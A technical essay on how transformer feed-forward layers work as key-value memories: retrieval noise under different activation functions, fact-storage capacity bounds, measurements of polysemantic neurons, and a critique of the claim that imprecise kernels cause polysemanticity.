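The same formula gives very different results for close relatives of ReLU. One is squared ReLU, max(0, x·k)², the activation that comes from Krotov and Hopfield's cubic energy. The fourth power of a mismatch averages 3d², and setting the negative half to zero halves this to 1.5d². The right key scores d², or d⁴ when squared. The ratio is therefore 1.5N/d², about 0.008 for the GPT-2 sizes, 256 times lower than for ReLU.

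A negative bias also helps. Consider ReLU(x·k − 2√d), which ignores any match less than two standard deviations above zero. Only 2.3% of the wrong keys now produce a response, about 70 neurons instead of about 1,536, and most of those responses are weak. The mean squared mismatch falls from 0.5d to about 0.0058d. The right key loses only 55 of its 768 points. The ratio is

N · 0.0058d / (d − 2√d)² ≈ 0.027.

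Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduces it to about 0.001. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the same technique. If the bias is at least as large as the overlap between any two keys, a function that is zero for negative inputs removes the noise completely.

The factor of 2 is therefore specific to one activation without a bias. Whether real layers are more precise depends partly on whether they learn biases that act as thresholds. GPT-2's layers have biases that could do this, but the layers in LLaMA and many other recent models have no biases.

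### Queries that only resemble a key

The derivation also assumes that the query equals a stored key, but in a transformer, the input to a feed-forward layer also carries information about the rest of the text. If the query has the usual length but a cosine of only 0.5 with the right key, that key's score falls by half, while the wrong keys match the query as strongly as before. The keys may also resemble one another. The last column of the table assumes an exact query and keys that share a common direction, which gives every pair of keys a cosine of about 0.5. All values are calculated from the formula for d = 768 and N = 3,072.

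| Score | Exact query, random keys | Query at cosine 0.5 | Keys at cosine 0.5 to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 16 | 770 |
| ReLU | 2 | 8 | 770 |
| Squared ReLU | 0.008 | 0.13 | 195 |
| ReLU(x·k − 2√d) | 0.027 | 0.13 | 660 |
| Exponential, τ = √d | 2×10⁻²⁰ | 2×10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ |

An inexact query multiplies ReLU's noise by four, but the squared and thresholded versions still return a fairly clean value. Keys that share a common direction degrade retrieval much more. Nearly all the mismatches are then positive, so ReLU removes almost nothing and loses its advantage over the linear memory. A larger bias would solve this problem. The average mismatch is 384, and a threshold two standard deviations above that, at 423, lowers the ratio to about 0.06.

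### How orthogonal are real activations?

Measurements suggest that the vectors inside language models cluster, but unevenly. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), citing a 2019 study by Ethayarajh, reports that two hidden states chosen at random from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5. The paper models each hidden state, the vector that a transformer passes from block to block, as a large shared vector plus noise, as in the table's last column. But hidden states are the layer's inputs before normalisation, and the layer's keys are separate weights. Training could produce keys that avoid the shared direction, so 770 is not an estimate of the noise in a real layer.

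*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examined what each layer of a Llama model adds to the hidden state. Over 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text, these contributions clustered in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Contributions of neighbouring layers to different tokens had an average cosine close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. For random vectors, the standard deviation would be 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.033 in about 940. If a layer's keys were similarly confined, d in the noise formula would be about 940 instead of 4,096, and the calculated noise for ReLU would be more than four times higher.

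The values seem to fit the assumption better. *JoMA* (2023) measured the absolute cosines between neurons' output weights in Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. The weight vectors stayed almost orthogonal throughout training, although each layer has four times as many vectors as dimensions.

Nearly orthogonal values may not be enough for a ReLU memory, however. ReLU activations are never negative, so any direction the values share adds up across neurons. If the average cosine between two values were 0.01, this would add about 20 to the ReLU memory's ratio of 2. The linear memory would avoid this increase because its positive and negative activations cancel. The accumulated vector is nearly the same for every input of a given length, so a bias on the layer's output could subtract it.

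Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025), in *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, treated the layer's second matrix on its own as a linear memory whose key is the whole list of activations. They measured the angles between these lists in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B. The lists were relatively orthogonal for randomly selected tokens, which suggests little interference, but significantly less orthogonal for subject tokens, the words that name what a fact is about. Interference therefore seems to be greater for the tokens that matter most for recalling facts, and Gupta and colleagues warn that editing one fact could alter related ones.

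### Choosing the output weights for recall

In the noise formula, each neuron's output weights equal the value the memory should return. But training can adjust these weights so that interference from other neurons helps produce the right answer.

The earlier three-neuron layer has keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and values (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−4, 5). The second key also activates the third neuron, so the layer returns (−1, 5) instead of (3, 0). The third key gives activations of 0, 1 and 2, so the layer returns (−5, 10) instead of (−4, 5).

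With the same keys, the same ReLU and no bias, changing the second neuron's output weights to (10, −5) and the third's to (−7, 5) makes all three recalls exact. The second key returns (10, −5) + (−7, 5) = (3, 0), and the third returns (10, −5) + 2·(−7, 5) = (−4, 5). The first key still returns (1, 2).

This works whenever the table of activations, with a row for each stored key and a column for each neuron, has an inverse. A linear layer cannot do it for more than d unrelated pairs, because its table has rank at most d. With ReLU the rank can be higher. The memory as a whole then returns clean values, but we can no longer read them from individual neurons. For example, (10, −5) is not one of the stored values.

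### A noisy vector can still identify the right answer

A language model scores possible next words by dot products with a fixed list of output vectors, so recall succeeds if the right item gets the highest score. In the ReLU memory with a ratio of 2, the noise is spread over 768 dimensions, so only a small part of it points towards any particular wrong value. If we scale the right value's score to about 1, the wrong values' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The largest of the 3,071 wrong scores is around 0.2, far below the right value's score.

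Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out exactly when this succeeds for a d × d matrix with random keys and values. Each wrong score has a standard deviation of about √N/d, so the largest of N such scores is about √(2N log N)/d, which reaches 1 when d² = 2N log N. They proved that this threshold is exact as d and N grow. If d²/(N log N) stays above 2, some matrix almost certainly ranks the right value first for every key, and if it stays below 2, almost certainly none does.

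The matrix S from Kohonen's and Anderson's papers, the plain sum of products, is enough to recall every pair when d²/(N log N) is above 8. Between 2 and 8, it fails on a small share of the keys. The proof handles these keys by reserving a few coordinates for corrections and storing everything else in the rest. For 3,072 pairs in 768 dimensions, this ratio is about 24, so even the linear memory, with four times as much noise as signal, should recall every pair. If the limits are taken at face value, the plain sum could hold about 8,200 pairs at this width and the best matrix about 28,700. With 28,700 pairs, the formula of Zhong and colleagues gives the plain sum 37 times as much noise as signal.

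Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found that the right scores vary widely in the plain sum, so some are too low to win. The optimised matrix that training finds instead lifts each right score just above the level that the best wrong score is likely to reach. For two linear layers with a narrow hidden layer between them, their limit on N log N/d² falls from 0.50 to 0.46 when the hidden layer has d/2 units, and to 0.31 when it has d/4. They proved the limit in these narrow cases for a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of wrong answers, and showed that at least as much can be stored in the original problem.

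Some uses of memory don't need the right answer to score highest, because a later layer can choose between the candidates. Barnfield and colleagues therefore studied a looser goal, in which the right answer's score has to beat the average score of the top few per cent of wrong answers. If that share is 1%, the capacity by their formula is about 0.123d² pairs, where d is the width. At a width of 768, this is about 73,000 pairs, and the right answer is in the top 1% for all but a vanishing share of them.

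### More facts than neurons

With one pair per neuron, a layer with N neurons stores N pairs, however wide its input is. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, showed that a feed-forward layer can store many more. They gave each of F facts a random input vector and a random output vector, both of width d, and counted a fact as stored if the layer's output had its largest dot product with the right output vector. They proved that suitable weights exist with high probability if Nd is at least F times some power of log F, up to a constant. Since the layer has 2Nd weights, its capacity grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but if F log F could equal Nd, a layer the size of GPT-2 small's would hold about 190,000 facts, more than 60 per neuron.

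The proof starts with random keys. If fact f has input vector e_f and output vector u_f, neuron i receives the output weights

v_i = (1/N) Σ_f u_f p(k_i·e_f),

where p is a polynomial of degree q from a standard family, the Hermite polynomials. Every neuron's output weights therefore contain a little of every fact. When we add up the contributions of many neurons, most of the random variation averages out, and the output for an input x is approximately Σ_f u_f (e_f·x)^q. This is a memory whose keys are the facts' input vectors and whose kernel is a power of the dot product, which suppresses weak matches. The full proof needs a more complicated version of this construction. ReLU acts on the individual neurons, but the kernel that governs interference between facts is much sharper than ReLU.

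Nichani and colleagues also trained ReLU layers by gradient descent, with one, two, four or eight neurons per input dimension. They measured F, the largest number of facts that a layer could recall with at least 99% accuracy, and found that F log F grew in proportion to Nd. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* also reports an experiment with only 32 possible answers, in which F itself grew in proportion to Nd. The logarithm appears in the first result because the number of competing answers grows with the number of facts.

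A second theorem covers a one-layer transformer whose input contains a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. The model can answer every question correctly if the number of feed-forward weights grows almost in proportion to the number of facts and the attention layer is large enough to pick out the subject and relation. Attention weights can store the facts instead.

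In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built layers that map each input to a short code and then expand the code linearly into an output. These layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues. Dugan and colleagues also found that the best output for a fact is often not its stored value. Suppose the correct value is (1, 0) and another value is (2, 0). Returning (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and 2, so the wrong value scores higher. Returning (−1, 0) gives them −1 and −2, so the correct value scores higher, although this output would be a serious error as measured by the inverse signal-to-noise ratio.

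They therefore proposed measuring instead how clearly the best possible outputs can separate each value from its competitors. This measure predicted the layer size needed to store a set of facts, with an R² (the share of the variation that a measure accounts for) above 0.97 for both constructed and trained layers. The largest cosine between any two values, a more obvious measure of overlap, had an R² of only about 0.44 for constructed layers and 0.10 for trained ones.

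Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, connected this work more directly to the noise calculation. They point out that Zhong and colleagues studied average retrieval quality, whereas a fact is lost if even one wrong answer scores higher. They therefore calculated the margin, the right answer's score minus that of a competitor. In their construction, each neuron multiplies two random linear functions of the input, which approximates the kernel (x·y)². For random inputs and outputs, the smallest margin over all facts and competitors is at least

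1 − C√(F log F/(Nd)),

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the square root is the interference. Keeping the margin positive requires Nd to grow in proportion to F log F, which matches the theoretical minimum for weights of fixed precision. If the vectors are clustered, the interference term grows by factors that measure how much the keys and values overlap.

Layers trained by gradient descent needed fewer weights than these constructions. Even the best version by Garcia and colleagues, which fits its weights to the particular facts by least squares, needed 6 to 10 times as many. The experiments used small sets of synthetic facts and at most one transformer block, so they show what a feed-forward layer can store but not how a pretrained language model arranges its facts.

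When Garcia and colleagues placed a trained fact-storing layer behind an attention layer, a positive margin on exact queries was also not enough. Accuracy stayed low until the margin was well above zero, because attention passed on a slightly wrong query. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, puts the tolerable error in the query at about √(d/(F log F)) for a layer of width d that stores F facts with keys of length 1. At a width of 768, that is about 0.18 for 3,072 facts but only 0.026 for 100,000, so storing more facts at the same width requires more accurate queries.

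## How many neurons in language models respond to unrelated concepts?

Zhong and colleagues offered retrieval noise as a reason why neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but nobody has a reliable estimate of what percentage of neurons do. Researchers have found clear examples of polysemantic neurons and a smaller number that seem to respond to one concept, but for most neurons they can't name any concept. Most of the available figures measure how easily someone can describe a neuron, not how many concepts it responds to.

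### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest method, which Geva and colleagues used on their 160 keys, is to look for a common theme in the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. This can miss some of the neuron's triggers, because the top ten or 25 passages may all contain the same trigger, and a different collection of text may bring out another.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using BERT, a language model from 2018. Among 164,246 Quora questions, those that most activated a unit they call neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels were about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list alone would suggest a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are unrelated.

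For a sample of 25 neurons, two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top ten sentences, compared with 14% of lists of ten random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, which mix all of the vector's coordinates. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another.

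The "neurons" in this experiment are coordinates of the output vector of BERT's last layer, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer, so they lack a privileged basis. The result is a reason to be cautious about the method, but it doesn't measure polysemanticity in feed-forward layers.

Top examples can also be misleading for real feed-forward neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. On 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would think the neuron detected one German word fragment.

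### Looking at the whole range of activations

A more thorough method is to record a neuron's activations on every token, including weak activations. Researchers can then compute the neuron's average activation for each word in the vocabulary, or compare its activations inside and outside a given context. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that had seemed to respond to athletes in a particular sport. Most of them responded to anything related to that sport, while the hockey neuron seemed to respond to things related to Canada.

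Averages and distributions can still hide rare triggers. Judging by the two distributions, one neuron separated the titles of scientific papers from other text almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues counted activations, titles accounted for fewer than half. Title tokens are so much rarer than other tokens that a response to even a tiny share of the others adds up. The rest of the activations were on section headings, which are closely related to titles, but an unrelated trigger would have been just as hard to see in the distributions.

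A few examples are enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic, but showing that it is monosemantic requires ruling out every other trigger, however rare. Researchers should therefore expect to find more polysemantic neurons as they search more text.

### Probing for a known concept

Probing starts from a concept and looks for neurons that represent it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. Gurnee and colleagues restricted their probes to a small number of neurons, k, which they varied. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts the property. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

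Some of these properties were two-word phrases such as "social security", which mean something different from their parts. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from word pairs that share only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, these neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model can still identify the phrase by combining several of these neurons. The summed activations of three neurons that respond to "social security" separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination in the sample, because the other phrases each neuron responds to are different.

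Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also tended to have both large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues expected this combination in neurons that take part in superposition. In the noise calculation, a negative bias keeps partial matches from activating a neuron, so these early neurons may be much less noisy than the plain ReLU formula implies.

The best candidates for monosemantic neurons were in the middle layers and responded to the context as a whole, such as French text, code in the programming language Go or US patents. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly changed it on other text. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, removing a single neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. Even these neurons did not match their contexts exactly. The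 French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons were inactive on comments within code.

Probing can't measure what share of neurons is polysemantic, because it selects the neurons that best fit concepts the researchers chose in advance. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Suppose no single neuron identifies living female footballers, but three neurons together do. All three could be polysemantic, or they could be monosemantic neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer".

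### Having a language model write the explanation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 looked at text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

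Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. A neuron with a lower score isn't necessarily polysemantic. OpenAI points out that it could represent a single concept for which people have no word. Some of the low scores also reflect the quality of GPT-4's explanations, which were worse than those written by humans.

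A high score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations more strictly, by checking whether each neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. The paper also intervened on the neurons to see whether they affect how the model handles the concept, and found "little to no causal efficacy".

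### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

In a blind reading of Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues did not find the features of a sparse autoencoder much easier to read than neurons. The features should be much easier to read if polysemantic neurons are the reason a layer is hard to read. They also tested the features of a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input with few active features, and neurons with only the ten largest activations kept at each token. The table shows the human judgements of 50 units of each kind, all from layer 13, and the average score for automatic explanations.

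| Unit | Concept | Superficial pattern | No clear pattern | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 8 | 6 | 36 | 0.710 |
| Neuron, ten largest activations only | 9 | 9 | 32 | 0.772 |
| Autoencoder feature | 9 | 6 | 35 | 0.782 |
| Transcoder feature | 11 | 16 | 23 | 0.790 |
| Neuron with random weights | – | – | – | 0.679 |

The single annotator was also one of the authors. When asked to guess which kind of unit each list of texts came from, the annotator identified the ordinary neurons 86% of the time, because their activations were small and highly variable. For the other three kinds, the guesses were right only 13% to 28% of the time, so the judgement was effectively blind for those kinds but not for the neurons.

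The samples are also small. Of 50 neurons, 36 had no clear pattern, so the true share could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Neurons and autoencoder features scored almost the same, but the real difference could be 15 percentage points in either direction. The transcoder's lead over the neurons is too large to attribute to chance, although most of it comes from superficial patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

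The automatic scores have a different problem, which is that neurons with random weights also score high. One likely reason is that even random neurons respond similarly to similar inputs, so a description of some inputs helps predict the response to others. Ordinary neurons score 0.031 above this random baseline, and autoencoder features score 0.103 above it, more than three times as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gains over the baseline are 0.095 and 0.161. The paper's title calls neurons "nearly as interpretable" as autoencoders, which fits the raw scores better than the gains. But Ye and colleagues report a margin of about ±0.25 on each average, so none of these differences is secure.

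Keeping only the ten largest activations at each token closes most of the gap with the autoencoder, even though the keys and values are unchanged. A short explanation therefore seems to fit a neuron's strong responses better than its weak ones. This could be because many weak responses are interference from partial matches, but they could also carry information that a short explanation leaves out.

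Autoencoders and transcoders may not describe the layer's own features. Ye and colleagues compared each neuron's value with the output vectors of all the transcoder's features. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9, and 41% had none above 0.3. The experiment doesn't show whether the transcoder separated features that the neurons mix or learned features that the layer doesn't use.

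### How a polysemantic neuron can be useful in a circuit

We can also compare neurons with autoencoder features by counting how many of each a model needs for a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that together account for a behaviour. One behaviour was making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have" rather than "has". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the top neurons and fixed the others at their average activation over the test sentences.

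About 200 of some 459,000 neurons were enough to make the preference almost as strong as in the full model. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. The same number of autoencoder features did no better, and the results for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were similar.

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders for two reasons. Researchers treated the coordinates of the layer's output as neurons, which produced circuits about 100 times larger than those made of hidden units. They also estimated each unit's effect with a noisier method than RelP, which Arora and colleagues used. For a given input, RelP treats the non-linear steps as fixed multipliers and then follows the gradient back to each neuron.

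They also traced how the model answers a question asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, rescaling the group's activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

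These results show that few neurons matter for a task, but not that each neuron has a single meaning. In the gated layers of Llama, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Arora and colleagues list an automatic description for each sign. For one neuron in the agreement circuit, the positive description is about production processes in the chemical industry, and the negative one is about French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va". Another neuron responds to "There" and "Here" with one sign and to the letter G in the context of train stations with the other. In the Dallas circuit, a neuron in the group that promotes "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'".

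Such a neuron can be useful in the test sentences because its unrelated triggers are absent. "The secretaries near the cars", for example, has nothing to do with chemistry or train stations. If the neuron's activation still differs between singular and plural subjects, its value can push the output towards the right verb. The averages that replace the other activations come from the same kind of sentence, so the neuron's behaviour on other text doesn't affect the result. As with the overlapping features in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, sharing does little harm when the triggers rarely occur together. But editing the neuron's value to change how the model handles agreement would also affect the output on text about chemistry.

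### What counts as two concepts?

Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers. It could represent two unrelated concepts or just the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that common measures of superposition fail to distinguish these cases. They took 407 words with two distinct senses and compared feed-forward activations for pairs of sentences. In some pairs the same word appeared in different senses, and in others different words had the same sense.

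In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The effect was strongest in the early layers. When Ait Hou and Hwa examined neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word form. This figure covers only words with several senses, so it doesn't mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are misclassified. Correcting the score for word forms reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, which Ait Hou and Hwa call a conservative lower bound.

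Autoencoders have the same problem, with 18% to 36% of the features active on these words responding alike to both senses. But a unit that responds alike to two senses of a word doesn't necessarily represent one word. One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples is an autoencoder feature that is active on 47.5% of all inputs and responds alike to different senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". They say it encodes word form, but no single word form covers all 232, so the feature could just as well be polysemantic.

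The opposite error is to split one concept into several. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe the texts that most activate a neuron, break the descriptions into single conditions and group similar conditions together. They counted each group as one concept. By this count, neurons averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 concepts in the tested layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and between 4.5 and 5.5 in those of Llama-3.1-8B.

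Liu and colleagues' own examples suggest that these counts overstate the number of unrelated concepts. One Llama neuron has six final explanations, all about computer code: two concern the symbol "#", one the symbol "+", and the others faulty code, unfinished code and the start of a comment. Another neuron has three, for the town name "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and the names of towns in general. Each of these includes the one before it. The method groups descriptions rather than the activations themselves, and two similar conditions are enough to form a group, so part of the count depends on how GPT-4o words its answers. Liu and colleagues also chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more triggers than a typical neuron.

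### How common are polysemantic neurons?

The neurons judged by Ye and colleagues come closest to a random sample. Only 14 of the 50 had a clear pattern in their top ten texts. Allowing for the size of the sample, this annotator would have judged between about 17% and 42% of the neurons in that layer to have a single meaning. Some of those would also respond to other things in a wider range of text, so neurons that are both monosemantic and easy to recognise are probably a minority in that layer.

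The other 36 could be polysemantic, but they could also represent something with no simple description, or part of a feature that many neurons represent together. Nobody has sorted such neurons into these categories, so the share of polysemantic neurons in the layer could be well below 72% or above it. The case for widespread polysemanticity is strongest in early layers, where models have far more common phrases to recognise than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found convincing single-concept neurons in middle layers, but they did so by searching for particular concepts, so we can infer little about the average neuron from how many they found.

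To compare two designs of feed-forward layer, researchers need to run the same test on comparable models, with a baseline for random weights and an annotator who can't recognise the design from the size of the activations. They don't need an exact percentage of neurons that respond to unrelated concepts.

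## Why does one neuron respond to unrelated concepts?

Zhong and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to the imprecision of the ReLU kernel. The more common explanation is that a model has more features to represent than it has neurons. Training can also assign two features to one neuron by accident. The kernel explanation is the least developed of the three. A noisy output is different from a neuron with several meanings, and Zhong and colleagues don't state the assumptions needed to link the two.

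### The conjecture

Feed-forward layers use ReLU, even though the exponential kernel retrieves much more precisely. To explain this, Zhong and colleagues propose that "a kernel with lower retrieval precision encourages a more polysemantic key-value memory", in which several unrelated facts share the same keys. A memory of fixed width can then hold more knowledge, but its recall is noisier. They think this suits a feed-forward layer, which has to compress the whole training corpus into a fixed set of weights. An attention layer often has to find one particular token in the context, so it benefits from a precise kernel and from keys with a single meaning.

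They call this a hypothesis, and in a footnote they ask readers to treat the paper more as a blog post than as formal research. Their experiments vary the number of attention heads and test a new attention architecture on tracking swapped elements and finding paths in graphs. No experiment changes the activation function of a feed-forward layer or counts the concepts that activate a neuron. To support a link between the two, they cite Anthropic's experiment with SoLU, a sharper activation function.

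### From a noisy output to a shared neuron

In the noise calculation, each neuron stores one pair, and the noise comes from all the other neurons that respond to the query. With random keys, a ReLU neuron is active for about half of the keys in the memory, so it does respond to unrelated inputs, but nearly always weakly. In a layer the size of GPT-2 small's, a neuron's match with its own key is about 768, a typical match with a wrong key is about 28, and the largest of the 3,071 wrong matches is only about 100. An annotator who read the neuron's top examples would find one concept with a much stronger response than any other. The output still contains twice as much noise as signal, because about 1,500 weak responses add up.

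A neuron that is active on both academic citations and Korean text responds strongly to several concepts. The conjecture therefore has to explain why training would replace many weak responses with a few strong ones.

Precision can also change without changing which inputs activate a neuron. Squared ReLU is positive for exactly the same inputs as ReLU, but it reduces the calculated noise by a factor of 256. A layer can also recall values exactly with neurons that respond to several keys. In the earlier three-neuron layer with adjusted output weights, all three recalls were exact even though the third neuron was active for two of the three keys.

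A sharp kernel also doesn't prevent a neuron from responding strongly to unrelated concepts. Suppose a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent two such concepts, and a neuron has the key a + b. Its match with either concept is 1, so the neuron responds equally to a and b whether it uses ReLU, squared ReLU or the exponential. When both concepts are present, the match is 2, which doubles the response with ReLU and quadruples it with squared ReLU.

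Some of the assumptions the argument still needs are plausible. There are probably more facts worth storing in a layer than the layer has neurons, since language contains a very large number of names and fixed phrases. The rest of the model can probably tolerate some noise, because the right answer can still rank first when the vector is noisy.

The noise formula implies that a less precise kernel stores fewer facts, so it is harder to see why imprecision would make room for more. At a width of 768, noise equals signal at 1,536 stored pairs for ReLU and at about 10²³ for the exponential. Zhong and colleagues may be thinking of the limited number of neurons instead. If each neuron responds to many inputs, the layer can use different combinations of neurons for different facts, and so store several facts per neuron. This argument is more promising, but it would need a calculation of facts per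 neuron for each kernel, which the noise formula does not provide.

Broad tuning alone doesn't explain why the facts that share a neuron are unrelated. A broadly tuned neuron responds to inputs that resemble its key, and inputs with similar vectors often have related meanings. To respond strongly to unrelated concepts, a neuron generally needs a key that combines their directions, such as a + b, and broad tuning doesn't by itself lead training to produce such a key.

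The linear kernel is also a problem for the conjecture. It is the least precise of the kernels, so by the conjecture it should encourage the most sharing. But Zhong and colleagues write, in discussing their own experiment with a linear kernel, that linear functions cannot have superposition. A linear layer also has no privileged basis, so it makes little sense to count the meanings of its neurons. The conjecture can therefore hold only among non-linear kernels, if at all.

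### More features than dimensions

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes superposition as a widely accepted explanation of polysemanticity. The main support for superposition comes from toy models, where researchers choose the features and know how often each occurs.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions came from such a model. Elhage and colleagues compressed a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector Wx, then reconstructed the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Column w_i of W is the direction that represents feature i, b_i is its bias, and a weight I_i sets how much errors on that feature matter. Without the ReLU, the loss that training minimises is approximately

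Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i·w_j)².

The sum over single features measures the error from leaving features out, and the sum over pairs measures the error from interference between overlapping directions. In a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions always adds at least as much error through interference as it removes by including the extra features, so the network represents only the most important ones.

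With the ReLU, the loss for inputs that contain a single feature at full strength becomes

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i·w_j + b_j)².

Interference now causes error only where w_i·w_j + b_j is positive. Two directions that point away from each other can overlap without causing error, and a negative bias also removes small positive overlaps. In the pentagon, each feature adds 0.31 to each of its two neighbours. If the network lengthens every direction from 1 to about 1.20 and sets every bias to −0.447, a feature of strength 1 comes back as 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbours receive 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. But the negative bias distorts weaker features, so a feature of strength 0.5 comes back as only 0.28.

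The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. Suppose the unit computes h = x_1 − x_2, and the network reconstructs x_1 as ReLU(h) and x_2 as ReLU(−h). If only x_1 is present, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network returns 0.8 and 0, which is exact. The reconstruction is also exact if only x_2 is present, at 0.3, because h is then −0.3. If both are present at these values, h is 0.5 and the network returns 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, a squared error of 0.18.

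Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. Suppose the features are equally important, and each is present independently with probability p, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The average squared error from sharing is p²/3. If the unit represents x_1 alone, the network can only output the average value of x_2, which leaves an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7 (about 57%). At p = 0.1, sharing gives an error of 0.0033, compared with 0.031 for representing one feature. Even then, representing one feature is better if it is more than about 17 times as important as the other.

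Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks of this size at each of many combinations of frequency and importance. The trained networks switched abruptly between sharing the unit and dropping a feature, much as the calculated losses suggest. In larger networks, doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features learned, as long as there were still plenty of features to learn.

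The hidden unit in this example has no ReLU, so it can use positive values for one feature and negative values for the other. An ordinary feed-forward neuron can't output negative values, but it can still respond to several features if each feature activates a different combination of neurons. With four neurons and six concepts, for example, each concept can activate a different pair of neurons at strength 1, so every neuron responds to three concepts. A unit in the next layer can detect a concept by adding the activations of that concept's two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. When only one concept is present, its detector outputs 1 and the other five output 0. But when two concepts are present, and one activates neurons 1 and 2 while the other activates neurons 3 and 4, all six detectors output 1, including the four for absent concepts. The three "social security" neurons that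 Gurnee and colleagues found seem to work in a similar way.

In these models, a linear readout allows no superposition, a ReLU allows features to share a dimension in opposite directions, and adding a negative bias also allows directions with small positive overlaps. Each change improves filtering and, by the noise formula, makes retrieval more precise, so precision and superposition increase together here, contrary to the conjecture. The comparison is imperfect because the toy model's ReLU is in the units that read the shared vector, whereas the conjecture is about the activation function of the shared neurons.

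### Dividing up a layer's capacity

Superposition does not have to affect every feature equally. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how much of a layer each feature should get. They defined the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²,

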